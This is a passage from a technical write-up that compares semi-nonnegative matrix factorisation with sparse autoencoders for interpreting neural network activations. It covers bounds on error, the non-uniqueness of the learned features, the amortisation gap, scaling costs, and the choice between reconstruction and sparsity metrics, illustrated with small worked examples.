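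$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} (c_i + s)\,b_i + s\,z_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} c_i\,b_i$$

The shift has the same direction for every activation and differs only in size, so one new feature is enough for all of them. Applying this to the SVD with k − 1 features gives the bound.

For example, take three activations that are 3, −1 and −2 times the vector (1, 2). The SVD needs one feature for them and semi-NMF needs two:

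$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -2 \\ 6 & -2 & -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With one feature, semi-NMF can reconstruct activations on only one side of the origin. The best solution fits the first activation and sets the other two codes to zero, which leaves a squared error of 25 out of a total of 70.

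The second feature here is just the negative of the first. The same thing happens in SAEs, whose codes are usually nonnegative too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhu and colleagues that trained SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite features.

### Small dictionaries fit almost as well as the SVD

Going from k − 1 to k features lowers the SVD's squared error by the square of the k-th singular value. The singular values are in decreasing order, so this reduction is at most 1/k of what the first k features capture. At its best, semi-NMF with k features therefore captures at least (k − 1)/k of what the SVD captures, which is 99% for 100 features and 99.6% for 256.

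PCA differs slightly from the SVD because it normally subtracts the mean first. With two components, its reconstructions lie in a plane, and a large enough triangle in that plane contains them all. By the same reasoning, k + 1 semi-NMF features can always match PCA with k components.

These guarantees apply to the best solution, which an algorithm may not find, but in practice the difference can be small. Gillis and Kumar fitted semi-NMF to face images, radar signals and artificial waveforms, using 3 to 49 features. After 100 rounds from random starts, the average errors were 0.01% to 1.6% above the SVD's.

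If semi-NMF and PCA reach similar errors with a few hundred features, we learn almost nothing about whether they found similar features. The two reconstructions can even be identical. Gillis and Kumar prove that semi-NMF can reproduce A<sub>k</sub> exactly with k features if all its nonzero columns lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. The activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) don't meet this condition because they surround the origin, so semi-NMF needs three features for them even though they are two-dimensional. Activations with their mean subtracted never meet it, because they add up to zero and so can't all have a positive inner product with the same direction.

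### Exact reconstruction with d + 1 features

Activations with d entries form a matrix of rank at most d, so semi-NMF can reconstruct them exactly with d + 1 features. The d coordinate axes plus a vector whose entries are all −1 form a dictionary that works for all data. For example, when d = 2, the activation (1, −2) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 2 times (−1, −1).

A dictionary needs at least d + 1 vectors to reconstruct every possible d-dimensional activation with nonnegative coefficients. Hare (2015), in *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets*, derives this from an older theorem. If the nonnegative combinations of some vectors fill the whole space, the vectors still span the space after one of them is removed, so at least d must remain.

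The universal dictionary is useless for interpretation, since its features are the original neurons and one constant vector. But it means that we can't blame the nonnegativity constraint for the error of an overcomplete semi-NMF. The error must come from somewhere else:

- a sparsity penalty, or another restriction on the codes or features
- an optimisation that stopped early or got stuck
- the encoding of new data, if the solver takes too few steps or the new activations fall outside the cone that fitted the training data

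SAEs can also reach zero error trivially. With 2d features, the encoder can compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), and the decoder can subtract the second from the first.

It is difficult to reach a low error with few active features. By a classical result in convex geometry, any point in the cone generated by a set of d-dimensional features has an exact nonnegative code with at most d active features. For the 768-dimensional activations that Nelson and colleagues study, this bound allows up to 768 active features, whereas their SAEs use 40.

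### Different features with the same error

A low error doesn't determine the features. Suppose an activation has codes y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> for the features z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>. For any t ≥ 0,

$$y_1 z_1 + y_2 z_2 = y_1\,(z_1 - t z_2) + (y_2 + t y_1)\,z_2.$$

The right-hand side replaces z<sub>1</sub> with a different feature, and both codes are still nonnegative. Any semi-NMF with two or more independent features is therefore one of infinitely many solutions with the same error. More generally, ZY equals (ZQ)(Q⁻¹Y) for any invertible matrix Q, and the new factors are a valid semi-NMF as long as Q⁻¹Y has no negative entries. Some choices of Q only reorder or rescale the features, which is harmless, but others change the features' directions.

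With t = 1, the feature (2, −1) from the previous section's worked example becomes (2, −4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the original. Both dictionaries reconstruct the three activations exactly:

| Activation | Codes for (2, −1) and (0, 3) | Codes for (2, −4) and (0, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, −1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (0, 3) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (4, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 |

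Both dictionaries contain the feature (0, 3), but its codes differ between them. A researcher would conclude from the first dictionary that the feature is absent from the activation (2, −1), and from the second that it is as strong there as in an activation equal to (0, 3).

Ordinary NMF limits this freedom because its features must also be nonnegative, which restricts how far they can tilt. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), if both factors are spread out widely enough, Q can only reorder and rescale the features. Semi-NMF has no such limit on its features, so two runs can end with equal errors but different features. How often this happens on real activations has to be measured.

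With an overcomplete dictionary, many codes can fit the same activation, and requiring the fewest nonzero entries does not always narrow them to one. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, but it is also the first plus the third. Both codes have two nonzero entries. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAE encoders with the same accuracy and the same limit on active features will activate different features. In their TopK SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M, matched features from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 40%.

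### Choosing the tightest cone

One way to remove the ambiguity is to prefer the narrowest cone that fits the data. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) rescales the factors so that each feature's codes sum to one across the samples, then chooses the exact factorisation with the smallest determinant of ZᵀZ, which measures how much space the features span. In the example above, this determinant is 1,296 for the original pair of features and 8,100 for the tilted pair, so the criterion selects the original.

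They prove that the criterion recovers the true features, up to order and scale, if the features are linearly independent and the codes are "sufficiently scattered". With two features, sufficiently scattered means that some activations use only the first feature and others use only the second. With three features, each activation's codes can be rescaled to add up to one and plotted as a point in a triangle, and these points must surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. The theorem doesn't restrict the signs of the features, so it applies to semi-NMF.

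Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, point out that researchers usually call such methods NMF, although semi-NMF would be more accurate. They also note that scattered codes must contain zeros, since each of the k features has to be absent from at least k − 1 activations. If the codes are only scattered, even a tiny amount of noise in the data can move the solution far from the truth. Barbarino and colleagues prove that a stronger version of the condition protects the solution, but the noise their general theorem allows shrinks roughly as k<sup>−3.5</sup>, all else being equal. The true tolerance may be higher, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

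In *Tight Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Dreisigmeyer (2017) argues that volume is the wrong measure when features can have negative entries. Two unit vectors at 60 degrees span the same area as two at 120 degrees, although the second pair forms a much wider cone. His method instead limits the largest angle between any two features. It assumes the data lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and he doesn't prove the solution is unique.

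Neither approach helps with the overcomplete dictionaries that researchers usually compare with SAEs. If k is larger than d, the features can't be linearly independent, so the determinant of ZᵀZ is always zero. When the cone fills the whole space, there is also no narrow cone to find.

### Requiring sparse codes

Sparsity can determine an overcomplete dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, rederive a classical theorem for codes with at most s nonzero entries. Given unlimited noiseless data, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale if any 2s features are linearly independent and the data cover every combination of s features with enough variety.

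The condition involves 2s features because the difference between two codes for the same activation has at most 2s nonzero entries. This difference reconstructs to zero, so if every set of 2s features is independent, the two codes must be equal. At most d vectors can be independent in d dimensions, so s can be at most d/2. The theorem gives no guarantee for ordinary semi-NMF, in which most code entries are nonzero.

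The condition is also hard to check, because finding the smallest dependent set of features is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025). *Position* (2025), which argues for more consistent SAE features, proves that a TopK SAE satisfies the condition if it reconstructs all its data perfectly and every possible sparse code occurs. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so this result describes an ideal case.

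Nelson and colleagues replace these requirements with weaker ones. They require features to be nearly perpendicular to one another only within each combination that is active on an actual pair of inputs. If the codes are also varied enough, two SAEs with small errors must have nearly the same features and codes, and the differences shrink to zero as the errors do.

They tested this on artificial data made from 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions. An SAE with a five-step encoder and codes of either sign recovered almost the same active features in every run, with an overlap of 99.7%. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest error of the four SAEs they compared, but the overlap was only 37.5%, slightly below that of the TopK SAE. They attribute the low overlap to optimisation. But real activations may not be sparse combinations of any fixed dictionary, in which case there would be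 no true features for the runs to recover.

### When the best solution is computable

Finding an exact semi-NMF is easy. Gillis and Kumar show that the smallest possible number of features is either the rank of A or one more. Linear programming can efficiently determine which, by searching for a direction that has a positive inner product with every nonzero activation. For ordinary NMF, *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (2007) proved that even the exact problem is NP-hard.

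The best approximation, by contrast, is NP-hard to find even with a single feature. In that case, scale the codes so that their squares add up to one, and write them as a column vector y. The best feature is then Ay, and the squared error is

$$\|A\|_F^2 - y^\top (A^\top A)\,y.$$

The task is to maximise the last term without using negative codes, a problem known as nonnegative PCA. If negative codes were allowed, the SVD would solve it. With the constraint, we must choose which activations to leave out, as in the earlier example with 3, −1 and −2, and there can be exponentially many choices. Gillis and Kumar base their hardness proof on this one-feature problem.

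*A Geometric Perspective on Polynomially Solvable Convex Maximization* (2026) gives an algorithm that is efficient if the rank of AᵀA is fixed. But its running time includes a factor of the number of activations raised to the power of that rank, so it is far too slow for a layer with hundreds of dimensions.

Some cases have no best solution. For the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the features (1, δ) and (−1, δ) give a squared error of 2δ², which approaches zero as δ shrinks but never reaches it. The codes of the third activation grow without limit as δ shrinks, with both reaching 50 at δ = 0.01. Gillis and Kumar consider such cases unlikely in practice.

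If the columns of A<sub>k</sub> lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin, a simple transformation of the SVD gives an optimal semi-NMF. This condition nearly always holds for nonnegative data, such as activations recorded after a ReLU, so Gillis and Kumar question whether semi-NMF makes sense for such data. After their transformation, each feature's code is usually zero for only one activation, so a solution with the lowest possible error can have almost no sparsity.

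### The 2025 claim of a global solution

Lu (2025) claims in *A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* to find the global optimum for data of any sign without iteration. The method uses only an eigenvalue decomposition and a series of geometric projections, which all run in polynomial time, so if the claim were true in general, it would prove that P = NP.

In the optimality proof, Lu argues that the truncated SVD, A<sub>k</sub>, gives the best rank-k approximation when codes can have any sign. This was already known, and semi-NMF requires nonnegative codes. Lu's method then looks for k features whose nonnegative combinations include every column of A<sub>k</sub>. Such features usually exist for nonnegative data, the case that Gillis and Kumar had already solved with the SVD, but they may not exist for data with mixed signs. For example, if the activations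 are 3, −1 and −2 times (1, 2), the SVD can fit them exactly with one feature, but semi-NMF can't.

When the data have mixed signs, Lu's algorithm moves the tip of the cone away from the origin. In this example it puts the tip at −2.05 times (1, 2) and returns 5.05 times (1, 2) as the feature. Measured from the new tip, the codes are 1, 0.21 and 0.01, all nonnegative. But every reconstruction must then include the tip as an offset, which semi-NMF does not allow. Lu's formula for the codes omits this offset, and here it gives 0.59, −0.20 and −0.40, two of which are negative.

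The problem doesn't appear in the experiments because they use only nonnegative data. On a dataset of 178 wines, Lu reports an error of 8.5 with seven features, against 69.6 for an iterative semi-NMF algorithm. The best semi-NMF with seven features can't have a larger error than the SVD with six, which is about 13.95. The iterative algorithm was therefore far from the optimum, and the comparison is little evidence against a properly fitted semi-NMF.

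## Why semi-NMF serves as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

A baseline is most informative when it differs from the method under test in only a few ways. Like an SAE, semi-NMF has a linear decoder and nonnegative codes, but it has no trained encoder and, in its basic form, does not encourage sparsity.

| Part | Semi-NMF | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder | linear, Zy | linear, Zy + b |
| Codes | nonnegative | nonnegative |
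| Encoding | an optimisation for each activation | one trained layer |
| Sparsity | none, or an L1 penalty | an L1 penalty, TopK or a learned threshold |
| What fitting adjusts | Z and every code | Z, the encoder weights and the biases |
| Data | often a sample whose codes fit in memory | millions to billions of activations, in small batches |

The parts that semi-NMF and SAEs share determine which reconstructions are possible. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes SAE reconstructions as lying in a sparse nonnegative span, which is semi-NMF's cone with a limit on how many features each reconstruction can use. For a TopK SAE, each reconstruction lies in one of many narrower cones, one for each set of K features.

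The SAE's decoder bias b also moves the tip of these cones away from the origin. Semi-NMF has no bias, so it may have to use one feature to represent the average activation. Fel and colleagues standardised every entry of the activations before fitting, which largely removes this difference.

### Free codes and a fixed number of features

Semi-NMF is non-parametric in the sense that it has no encoder weights. Each activation's code is a set of k free numbers, and fitting can change one code without affecting the others. An SAE computes all its codes with the same encoder weights, so a change to the weights that improves one code may make another worse.

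"Nonparametric" has a looser meaning here than in statistics, where it usually describes a model whose number of parameters can grow with the data. The codes do grow this way, with kn parameters for n activations, but the dictionary stays the same size because the researcher chooses the number of features, k, in advance.

Semi-NMF is simpler than an SAE because its codes follow from the dictionary and the objective, with no separate rule to learn. But it has more numbers to fit once there are somewhat more activations than dimensions, because it has k code entries for each activation, while an SAE's encoder matrix has kd entries in total.

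### Encoding a new activation

To encode an activation a that was not in the fitted matrix, one keeps Z fixed and solves

$$\min_{y \ge 0} \; \|a - Zy\|_2^2.$$

This problem, called nonnegative least squares, is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a local minimum with a higher error. The solution is also easy to check. The remaining error r = a − Zy must have an inner product of zero with every feature whose code is positive, and of zero or less with every feature whose code is zero. Otherwise, changing the feature's code would improve the fit.

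Take the features (2, −1) and (0, 3) from the earlier examples and a new activation, (−1, 2). Without the sign constraint, the codes −0.5 and 0.5 fit it exactly. Since the first code is negative, we drop the first feature and fit the second one alone:

$$y_2 = \frac{(0,3)\cdot(-1,2)}{(0,3)\cdot(0,3)} = \frac{6}{9} \approx 0.67$$

The reconstruction is (0, 2) and the squared error is 1. The remaining error, (−1, 0), has an inner product of −2 with the dropped feature, so bringing that feature back would not help. If we had set the negative code to zero and kept the other at 0.5, the squared error would have been 1.25.

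With more features, trying every combination takes too long. The classic active-set algorithm adds the feature with the largest inner product with the remaining error, refits the codes, and removes features whose codes would turn negative. It stops after a finite number of steps but is slow for large dictionaries, so researchers often use projected gradient descent instead.

If the dictionary is overcomplete, several codes may give the same lowest error, so the code the solver finds can depend on its starting point. An SAE always gives the same code for the same activation.

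Some comparisons encode new activations with a fixed formula instead of running a solver. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele et al., 2026), a paper on splitting the neurons of vision and language models into simpler units, evaluates semi-NMF as a frozen encoder and dictionary so that it can be scored with the same metrics as SAEs. However, a fixed formula can give semi-NMF a worse code than minimising its own objective would.

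### The encoder as a learned shortcut

With an L1 penalty of strength μ, the projected-gradient step from codes of zero becomes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\,Z^\top a \;-\; \frac{\mu}{2L}\right),$$

where L is again the largest eigenvalue of ZᵀZ. This is still a linear map followed by a ReLU, as in an SAE encoder, with Zᵀ/L as the weight matrix and −μ/(2L) as the bias of every feature. Training lifts both restrictions. The weights no longer have to match the dictionary, and each feature gets its own bias.

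After the first step, a solver would repeatedly compute the remaining error and correct the codes. An SAE stops after that step, and training adjusts its weights to make the resulting error as small as possible.

Some designs combine features of iterative solvers and trained encoders. LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010, turns a small number of solver steps into network layers and trains their weights. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) uses a network of this type to produce initial codes, which an iterative solver then refines.

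The TopK rule is a simplified version of matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what is left. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) describes its TopK encoder as the first step of nonnegative matching pursuit, applied to all features at once without subtraction.

They also point out that because an ordinary TopK SAE trains its encoder separately from its dictionary, a feature with long encoder weights or a large bias can be among the K largest even when its direction matches the activation poorly. This can't happen in semi-NMF, where a code depends only on the activation and the dictionary.

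### The amortisation gap

Replacing many separate optimisations with one trained function is called amortised inference, because the cost of training is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost in the process. For one activation and an encoder f, we can write it as

$$\|a - Z f(a)\|_2^2 \;-\; \min_{y} \|a - Zy\|_2^2,$$

where y ranges over the codes that the sign and sparsity rules allow. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

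Even the two-feature example has a gap. The encoder that gives exact codes for activations inside the cone is the inverse of Z. For (−1, 2), which is outside the cone, it computes −0.5 and 0.5, and the ReLU turns these into 0 and 0.5. The squared error is 1.25, compared with 1 for the best nonnegative codes, so the gap is 0.25.

A gap can also appear when a perfect sparse code exists. In the earlier example, three unit features lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. If at most two can be active, every activation has exactly one correct nonnegative code. An encoder that uses the features themselves as its weights gives the correct code, (1, 0, 0), for the first feature alone. But it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the sum of the first two features, when the correct code is (1, 1, 0). Doubling the weights corrects the second code but changes the first to (2, 0, 0). Multiplying them by 4/3 leaves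 a squared reconstruction error of 1/9 in both cases.

No other weights or biases would solve the problem, because a ReLU unit's output follows a single linear formula wherever the unit is active, while the formula for a feature's correct code depends on which other feature is present. Projected gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to the correct code in both cases.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version. It assumes that features outnumber the input's d dimensions, that inputs can combine at least two features, and that the dictionary keeps different sparse codes distinguishable. An SAE encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity then has a nonzero amortisation gap, because its outputs before the nonlinearity span at most d dimensions, however many features there are. The theorem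 covers all possible sparse codes and doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be small on the activations that a network actually produces.

They also measured the loss on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. When the encoders used the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer recovered the codes nearly 10% better than an SAE, measured by correlation with the true codes. Optimising each code individually, starting from the SAE's output, did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10%. Part of that lead may come from the set-up, because the true codes were drawn from a normal distribution, so some were negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU can't output negative numbers.

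The results on a real language model were less favourable to solvers. On activations from GPT-2 Small, an iterative method left 7.0% of the variance unexplained and the SAE left 6.1%, although the iterative method used about half as many active features. A language model wrote descriptions of 500 features from each method and used them to predict where the features were active. The median score was about 0.6 for both the iterative method and the SAE, but 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. This is some evidence against the common concern that a stronger encoder would find less interpretable features. It does not address Bricken and colleagues' separate concern about features that the network itself does not use, because such features can still be easy to describe.

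In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the encoder or the dictionary caused SAE failures. They built artificial activations from known features and tested the methods on combinations of features that were missing from the training data. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the FISTA solver while keeping its dictionary hardly improved the recovery of the true codes. With the true dictionary, the same solver allowed a classifier to reach about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. The SAE therefore failed mainly because the features in its dictionary pointed in the wrong directions.

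Solving for each code did not guarantee a good dictionary either. A method that alternated between FISTA and dictionary updates learned good features in small problems, but with 5,000 features, the learned features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

A difference between semi-NMF and an SAE can come from the encoder, the dictionary or both. To separate these effects, a researcher can keep the SAE's dictionary and solve for the codes instead of using its encoder, which O'Neill and colleagues call inference-time optimisation. The solver needs the same sparsity limit as the SAE, because an overcomplete dictionary can fit almost anything with dense codes.

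### What each result would mean

Suppose an SAE reconstructs activations better than semi-NMF, but its features match recognisable concepts no better. The SAE's greater accuracy is useful for someone who wants to put the reconstruction back into the network, but it is no reason to prefer the SAE for discovering concepts. This result is plausible because reconstruction can improve without the features becoming more recognisable. Noroozi and colleagues cite work in which picking features one at a time improved the reconstruction of language model activations. It did not improve the detection of known properties from a few codes or reduce feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on inputs that a more specific one covers.

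An SAE could also learn better concepts than semi-NMF but reconstruct the data less accurately. A difference in sparsity would be the first explanation to check, since denser codes make a low error easier to reach but individual features harder to interpret. Adding an L1 penalty to semi-NMF would test this. If the SAE's concepts were still better at equal sparsity, its limited encoder might be helping by favouring features that a single layer can detect.

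If the SAE does better on both, the parts it shares with semi-NMF can't fully explain its success. But the encoder may not be the reason, because the SAE may also have had sparser codes, more data or better-tuned settings. Bağcı and colleagues reduce the difference in tuning by choosing semi-NMF's learning rate and sparsity penalty with the same criterion they use for their SAEs, which weights error and sparsity equally. But they scale both quantities within each family of methods, so the selected versions can still differ widely in sparsity.

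An SAE that does no better than semi-NMF on either measure still encodes new activations much faster, which may be reason enough to use it. But its recognisable features would no longer be evidence that a trained encoder is needed to find them. Equal scores would not show that either method had found the network's own features. Both assume that activations are sums of fixed directions with nonnegative weights, and if this is wrong, both can fail in the same way.

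### Why PCA and K-means are weaker controls

PCA has a linear decoder, like an SAE, but differs in almost every other respect. Its codes can be negative and are rarely zero, its features are perpendicular, and its encoder is linear. It also can't have more features than dimensions. With k = d it only rotates the activations, so the reconstruction is perfect but the codes are no sparser than the activations. If an SAE finds better concepts than PCA, any of these differences could be the reason.

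K-means has nonnegative codes and can have any number of centres, but it allows only one active feature per activation. If ten properties can each be present or absent independently, K-means needs 1,024 centres to represent all the combinations, whereas semi-NMF needs only ten features. An SAE may therefore reconstruct better than K-means only because it can add features together.

Fel and colleagues choose semi-NMF and convex-NMF as their classical baselines for similar reasons. Comparison with a weak control can still produce a surprising result. O'Neill and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Klindt and colleagues in which K-means outperformed SAEs on measures of interpretability in convolutional networks. Because K-means is so restricted, we learn more about an SAE when it loses to K-means than when it wins.

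### Memory and scale

The main objection to semi-NMF as a baseline is that it is usually fitted to less data than an SAE. The standard algorithm stores a code for every activation, so its memory use grows with the sample size. SAE training stores only the weights and can discard each batch after using it.

Bağcı and colleagues fitted semi-NMF on 400,000 tokens, about a sixth of the tokens available to the SAEs, to stay within the memory of their graphics processor. Their dictionary had 6,144 features for 768-dimensional activations, so the codes for that sample contain about 2.5 billion numbers. These take up 10 gigabytes in single precision, and their gradients take up another 10. The SAE's encoder matrix has 4.7 million entries and takes up about 19 megabytes.

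A smaller sample hurts rare features most. If a concept occurs in one token out of 100,000, a sample of 400,000 tokens contains about four examples of it, which is little data for learning its direction. Semi-NMF could therefore miss concepts that an SAE finds, even if the two methods would do equally well on the same data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments on artificial data confirm that sample size can matter. With 100 true features, the codes from FISTA dictionary learning correlated at about 0.5 with the true codes on the smallest samples and at about 0.98 with 1,000 activations. More data did not help the SAEs in the same way.

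However, the objection applies to the usual algorithm, not to the factorisation itself. Beattie and colleagues' batch method keeps only running totals and discards each batch's codes. Fel and colleagues fit semi-NMF by gradient descent with accumulation, and add an L1 penalty to control sparsity.

Working in batches avoids the memory problem but takes more computing time. Each projected-gradient step takes two multiplications by a k-by-d matrix, one to compute the reconstruction and one to compare the error with every feature. An SAE encoder takes one in total, so 100 solver steps require about 200 times as much work. Using fewer steps saves time, but the dictionary is then trained on codes that are not yet accurate.

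Solving for each code is computationally practical for dictionaries of moderate size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with 16,384 features on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers trained on the FISTA codes were more accurate than those trained on TopK SAE codes on all eight text datasets, averaging 95.8% against 94.6%. However, their method used an L1 penalty, and standard FISTA allows negative codes, so the experiment does not directly test semi-NMF.

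## How reconstruction and sparsity are measured and compared

Comparing semi-NMF with an SAE requires measuring at least how accurately each method reconstructs the activations and how many features it uses to do so. Papers calculate both in several ways, and the choice of formula alone can change a score by a few percentage points.

### The measures on a small example

The example in the table uses four activations from a layer with two neurons, and a dictionary with the features (2, −1), (0, 3) and (1, −3). The codes in the table give the lowest error that nonnegative codes can reach with this dictionary.

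| Activation | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Cosine similarity | Active features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−2, 1) | (0, 0.33, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.45 | 1 |

The usual measure of accuracy is R², which many papers call explained variance or the fraction of variance explained:

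$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|a_j - Zy_j\|_2^2}{\sum_j \|a_j - \bar a\|_2^2}$$

Here ā is the mean activation, which is (1, 1) in the example. The squared distances of the four activations from ā are 9, 5, 5 and 9, which sum to 28, so R² is 1 − 4/28, or 0.857. The normalised mean squared error (NMSE) is 4/28, or 0.143. Replacing every activation with the mean gives an R² of zero, and a reconstruction with a larger squared error than that gives a negative R².

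Other versions of the formula give the same reconstruction a higher score. Dividing by the squared lengths of the activations, without subtracting the mean, gives 0.889. Computing R² for each neuron and then averaging gives 0.900, because the second neuron, which has less variance and no error, now counts as much as the first. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) uses the variance of the error instead of its squared size. This ignores any constant offset in the reconstruction and gives 0.893.

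Cosine similarity compares only directions:

$$\cos = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \frac{a_j \cdot Zy_j}{\|a_j\|_2 \, \|Zy_j\|_2}$$

The average cosine similarity in the example is 0.862. If every reconstruction were half as long, the average would stay the same but R² would fall to 0.571, so cosine similarity doesn't show when a sparsity penalty has shrunk the codes uniformly. Cosine similarity can also be high for trivial reasons. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe satellite-image vectors that lie so close to their common mean that predicting the mean every time gives a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the R² of that prediction is zero.

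L0 is the average number of nonzero codes per activation:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \#\{\, i : y_{ij} > 0 \,\}$$

The example has five nonzero codes for four activations, so L0 is 1.25.

A feature is dead if it is never active. With u<sub>i</sub> for the share of activations in which feature i is active,

$$\text{dead share} = \frac{1}{k}\, \#\{\, i : u_i = 0 \,\}.$$

The three features are active in 50%, 75% and 0% of the activations, so one third of the dictionary is dead. On real data, the number of dead features depends on the sample, since a rare feature may not be active in it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a feature as dead if it is active on fewer than one token in a million.

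Feature use can be very uneven even when few features are dead. Baker and Li trained a TopK SAE on a one-layer language model and found that 99.3% of the SAE's features were active at least once in a million tokens, but 75.4% were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all features were used equally.

### Which semi-NMF codes count as zero

L0 is less well defined for semi-NMF than for an SAE, because semi-NMF's multiplicative updates leave small positive codes where there should be zeros. If the solver had left 0.009 in place of every zero in the table, L0 would be 3 instead of 1.25, though the reconstruction would hardly change.

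Counting only codes above a threshold of 0.01 brings L0 back to 1.25. A threshold of 0.5 lowers it to 1, because the code of 0.33 no longer counts. But removing that code makes the reconstruction of (−2, 1) zero and lowers R² from 0.857 to 0.821. A paper that reports the L0 of thresholded codes should therefore also report the R² computed from those codes, not from the full ones.

With a fixed threshold, the number of codes that pass also depends on the arbitrary lengths of the features. Shortening the feature (0, 3) to (0, 1) and tripling its codes leaves every reconstruction the same, but the code of 0.33 becomes 1 and passes the threshold of 0.5. Scaling all features to length one first avoids this. Ding and colleagues' rule, which compares each code with a thousandth of the average for its feature, is also unaffected by rescaling.

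The threshold matters much less with solvers that produce exact zeros, such as coordinate descent.

### The curve of error against L0

Both methods can trade accuracy for sparsity, an SAE through K or the penalty λ and semi-NMF through its L1 penalty μ. Each setting gives one point on a plot of NMSE against L0, and a range of settings gives a curve. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) relates this curve to information theory, where the rate is the number of bits needed to send a message and the distortion is the error in what arrives. For SAEs, the number of active features serves as the rate. The dictionary is treated as shared by sender and receiver, so it does not add to the rate.

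Suppose semi-NMF has an NMSE of 0.05 at an L0 of 60, and an SAE has an NMSE of 0.10 at an L0 of 20. We can't tell which is better, because semi-NMF's NMSE might be 0.08 or 0.20 if a stronger penalty lowered its L0 to 20. If one method has both lower error and lower L0, it is better in that comparison, but the other might still be better at a different L0.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) compared their SAE design, BatchTopK, with TopK and JumpReLU at about 16, 32 and 64 active features per token (L0). BatchTopK keeps the B × K largest values in a batch of B activations instead of the K largest for each activation, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets codes below it to zero. It has no setting that fixes L0 directly, so they had to vary its sparsity penalty until L0 was close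 to the target. Semi-NMF with an L1 penalty also lacks such a setting, and its penalty has to be tuned in the same way.

Even a complete curve can make the wrong dictionary look better. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the data contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equally often. If only one feature may be active at a time, the true dictionary reconstructs the first two points exactly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the third. Replacing (1, 0) with the mixture (0.85, 0.53) lowers the total error to 0.38, because the mixture fits (1, 1) much better, though it fits (1, 0) less well.

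Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. They generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. When L0 matched the true value of 11, the SAE learned the correct features. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

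Nobody knows the true L0 in a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which the learned features are closest to perpendicular on average, since mixing makes features resemble each other. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with this L0 were also the best at detecting known properties from a few codes. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If they are right, a comparison at a very low L0 may favour whichever method mixes features more effectively.

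*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* adds a term to the SAE loss that encourages neighbouring image patches to share features. The resulting SAEs recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On the vision model DINOv2, they also learned features that matched concepts better, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

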